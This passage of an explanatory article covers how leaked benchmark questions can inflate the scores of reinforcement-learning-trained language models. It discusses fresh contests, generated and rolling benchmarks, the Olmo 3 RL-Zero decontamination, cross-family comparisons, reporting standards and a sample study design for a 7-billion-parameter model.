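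Balunovic and colleagues say that most of the eight problems are easy and don't affect the overall results. A strong model that would solve 70% of them anyway could gain at most 2.4 problems, or 8 points, from having seen them all. The risk is greater for a small model that solves only two or three problems in total, because remembering a single solution could raise its score by a third or more.

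A single contest also gives an imprecise score. MathArena uses four answers per problem and calculates its margins of error as if all 120 answers were independent, which gives about ±9 points for a model that scores 50% on the AIME. If a model tends to solve a problem either every time or never, four answers give little more information than one, and the margin for estimating its ability on contests of this kind is closer to ±18 points. Combining several contests reduces the margin.

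Strong models are also running out of room to improve on mathematics benchmarks. Balunovic and colleagues warned that contests with numerical answers might saturate as early as 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's near-perfect mathematics scores in CAISI's tests suggest they were right. Models of around 7 billion parameters still have plenty of room to improve.

### Generated questions and rolling benchmarks

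Researchers can also use a program to write new questions instead of waiting for a contest. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generates questions about facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. Its program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries such as Lionel Messi's team, which changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then gives the model an updated Wikipedia article and asks which team Messi plays for. Harder questions require two steps, such as naming the coach of Messi's team. Human checkers judged about 97% of the benchmark's answers correct, and updating the benchmark needs no human work.

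The 12 models tested commonly scored lower on facts from after their cutoffs. The researchers say this points to likely contamination, but the drop could occur without leaked test questions. A model that reads the article badly can still answer a question about an older fact from memory, but for a newer fact its memory supplies the wrong team. The benchmark is therefore a good check on whether a model reads what it is given, but it doesn't test mathematical reasoning. RandomCalculation can generate endless new arithmetic problems, but it also tests only a narrow skill.

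Rolling benchmarks add new human-written problems over time. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems from sites such as LeetCode, so researchers can restrict a test to problems posted after a model's release. *AntiLeakBench* criticises this approach because a newly posted problem may repeat an older one, as happened with AIME 2025, and because regular updates take a lot of work. Two similar projects, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had barely added anything recently when the paper appeared.

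The protection also depends on using the latest problems. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on version 3 of LiveCodeBench. As with any other public benchmark, the problems in a fixed version like this can end up in the training data of later models.

### Starting from a fully open model

Ettinger and colleagues also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models and training data for studying the effect of RLVR "without data leakage confounding our conclusions". The models start from the Olmo 3 base model, so researchers can check what it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

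The mathematics set contains 13,300 problems from four public collections. The team removed duplicates and non-English problems from one collection, grouped similar problems in the other three and kept one from each group. It then removed problems that matched the pretraining data or the test sets, and those the base model solved in all eight attempts.

The matching rule compares runs of eight tokens and removes a training problem if it shares at least half of a test item's runs. A 40-token question has 33 runs. If a training problem copies the question but changes two well-spaced tokens, 17 runs still match and the filter removes it. With a third such change, only nine match and the problem stays in the training data. The rule also ignores stock phrases and runs made up mostly of single mathematical symbols, to avoid false matches.

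Cleaning the reinforcement learning problems keeps the researchers from rewarding the model for answers to problems it had already seen, but it can't remove test questions from the base model's memory. The team also did not filter test questions out of the pretraining data. Published data still needs checking, since Spiesberger and colleagues found a ZebraLogic leak in another Olmo 3 model's data.

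As a control, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which they take as evidence that their decontamination worked. That conclusion is too strong, because Olmo 2 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B didn't clearly improve with random rewards either, even though both show signs of exposure to MATH-500. The control does show that this set-up doesn't produce the false gains seen in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is what matters most when comparing training methods.

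The prompt may be part of the reason. The team found that simple prompts worked much better on the base model than the usual templates for reasoning models, and chose its prompts before training. This makes a method less likely to look good merely because it fixes a bad format.

Developers of other open models also publish how they cleaned their data, and the details affect which benchmarks are safe to use. The *K2-Horizon* team searched all its training data for questions from 208 benchmarks, but removed documents (88,625 in total) only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. A researcher who uses one of the other 190 can't assume that the team removed documents containing its questions.

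Researchers can also use a model trained on open data as a reference for one trained on closed data. *DCR* (2025) reports a contamination score of 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, a 2013 benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and 0% for InstructLM-1.3B, which trained on filtered public web text. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, since the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.8%. However, the models differ in much more than their exposure to SST-2.

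The main disadvantage of fully open models is that there are few to choose from. Searching trillions of training tokens also takes considerable computing power, and most searches miss reworded questions.

### Repeating the study on other families

If a training method improves Qwen, Llama and Olmo, contamination specific to Qwen can't fully explain the gains. This comparison matters because Shao and colleagues found two published methods that consistently improved Qwen2.5 but mostly failed on Llama and Olmo.

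A failure on another model family is harder to interpret. The method may have relied on leaked answers in Qwen, or the other model may have been too weak at mathematics to benefit, as Llama seemed to be on RandomCalculation. Testing a standard method with correct rewards on each family helps distinguish these explanations. If the standard method improves the model and the new one doesn't, the model was capable of improving and the new method is probably at fault.

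Models with different names may also share a source, as Qwen2.5 and the R1-Distill-Qwen models do. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think on worked solutions by QwQ-32B, a Qwen-team model, and used answers from Qwen3-32B as the preferred examples in preference tuning. A researcher who wants a comparison independent of Qwen would at least need to start from Olmo 3's base model. Different model families can also have the same leaked benchmark problems in their training data, because their developers all train on the public web.

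Each additional model family needs its own training runs, and probably its own prompt and settings. Zhang and colleagues tested three models, but all were Qwen, so it is unclear how well their method works on other families.

### Comparing two treatments of the same model

Most research on training methods compares how well one method works against another. If both methods start from the same model, they start with the same exposure to the test. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they write that "residual overlap should affect relative comparisons less than absolute scores".

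This is often true, but it depends on what the training does to remembered answers. In the formula for an inflated score, *c* was the share of exposed questions, and *p* and *m* were the accuracy on new and exposed ones. The difference between the two methods' scores is then

score difference = (1 − *c*)(*p*_A − *p*_B) + *c*(*m*_A − *m*_B)

Suppose that 30% of the questions are exposed and that method A raises accuracy on new questions from 50% to 60%, while B leaves it at 50%. Three outcomes are possible:

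- **Exposure cancels out.** If A also raises accuracy on exposed questions by 10 points, the scores differ by 10 points, as they should.
- **Exposure hides part of the gain.** If both methods get 90% of the exposed questions right, the scores are 69% and 62%. The 10-point improvement looks like 7.
- **Exposure creates a false gain.** If A has no effect on new questions but raises accuracy on exposed ones from 60% to 90%, its score is 9 points higher than B's although it is no better at solving new problems.

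Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards could produce a false gain in benchmark scores by making a model more likely to retrieve memorised answers. A different prompt can have the same effect. Starting from the same model therefore does not rule out contamination as the cause of a higher score when a treatment may change how well the model uses memorised answers.

Researchers can check for this by measuring A's lead over B on both an old test and a new one. *Seirênes* provides the figures for a comparison with DAPO, a common variant of GRPO that Zhang and colleagues trained on all three models with the same training budget. The table shows how far their method was ahead (in points):

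| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.7 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The method's average lead was 7.7 points on AIME 2024, which may have been in the models' training data, and 7.2 on AIME 2026, which can't have been. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are imprecise, but there is no evidence here that the method's advantage came from leaked questions.

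### A minimum standard for reporting results

Tu and colleagues propose a set of checks that researchers should complete before they claim that RLVR improved a model's reasoning. The standard has three parts:

- **Equal testing budgets.** The trained and untrained models get the same number of attempts and the same settings. Researchers report how accuracy changes with the number of attempts and repeat the test with at least three random seeds.
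- **Confidence and refusals.** Researchers report how often each model declines to answer, how accurate the models are on questions they all attempted, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model marks the answers, they also test how much the scores change when its instructions change.
- **A contamination check.** Researchers search the training data where it is available, run partial-prompt tests at several lengths, and include at least one test that shows no sign of memorisation. They can still report a contaminated benchmark, but only as a measure of recall.

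Unequal or unclear evaluation budgets can affect scores as much as contamination does. Open-RS3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, had a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% when they averaged 32 answers per problem under standard settings. Differences in how often models refuse to answer can also make comparisons misleading. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B left only 102, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was less accurate on the questions both attempted (10.5% against 12.5%).

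The contamination check is the hardest part to apply. Tu and colleagues did not search any training data, and nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's. They also want the clean test to show no recall "even at large prefixes". This is too strict, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of a few AIME 2025 problems from an 80% prefix without having seen them. Using a 60% prefix and comparing the results with other model families would avoid this problem.

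### A worked choice for a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a researcher in December 2026 wants to know whether a new reinforcement-learning method beats GRPO on a model of about 7 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 7B base model is a good starting point because its training data is public and its developers have already run a random-reward control. Qwen2.5-7B is a useful second model from a different family. Its training data is secret, but the model predates any contest from 2025 or 2026, and earlier studies have shown that it responds to reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B could be a third if there is enough money.

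The researcher can train on the 13,300 RL-Zero problems, which came out before the February 2026 contests, and test on the roughly 60 clean problems from AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. Those may be too hard to use alone, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 5.3% and 2.7% on them, so the researcher should add perhaps 200 newly written problems about as hard as those in MATH. MATH-500 can stay in the study as a measure of recall.

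Each model needs three kinds of training run: GRPO with correct rewards, the new method, and GRPO with random rewards. All three use the same problems and number of steps. Before training, the researcher tries several prompts on the model, using problems that are not in the test sets, and keeps the best prompt throughout. With three random seeds and two model families, this makes 18 runs. A researcher with enough compute for only six could compare GRPO with the new method on Olmo 3, but the result would apply only to that model.

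The number of test problems limits how small an improvement the study can detect. If the difference between the two methods' success rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across problems, the average difference on the 60 problems from the two contests has a standard error of 25/√60, or 3.2 points. A lead would have to be about 6.5 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance. With all 260 problems, about 3 points would be enough, before allowing for variation between training runs.

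If the new method beats GRPO on the fresh problems in both families, leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain. If it leads by 15 points on MATH-500 but by only 1 on the fresh problems, the researcher shouldn't claim that it improves reasoning. If it helps only Qwen2.5, even on fresh problems, the method may depend on a trait of that model, such as its tendency to reason in code.
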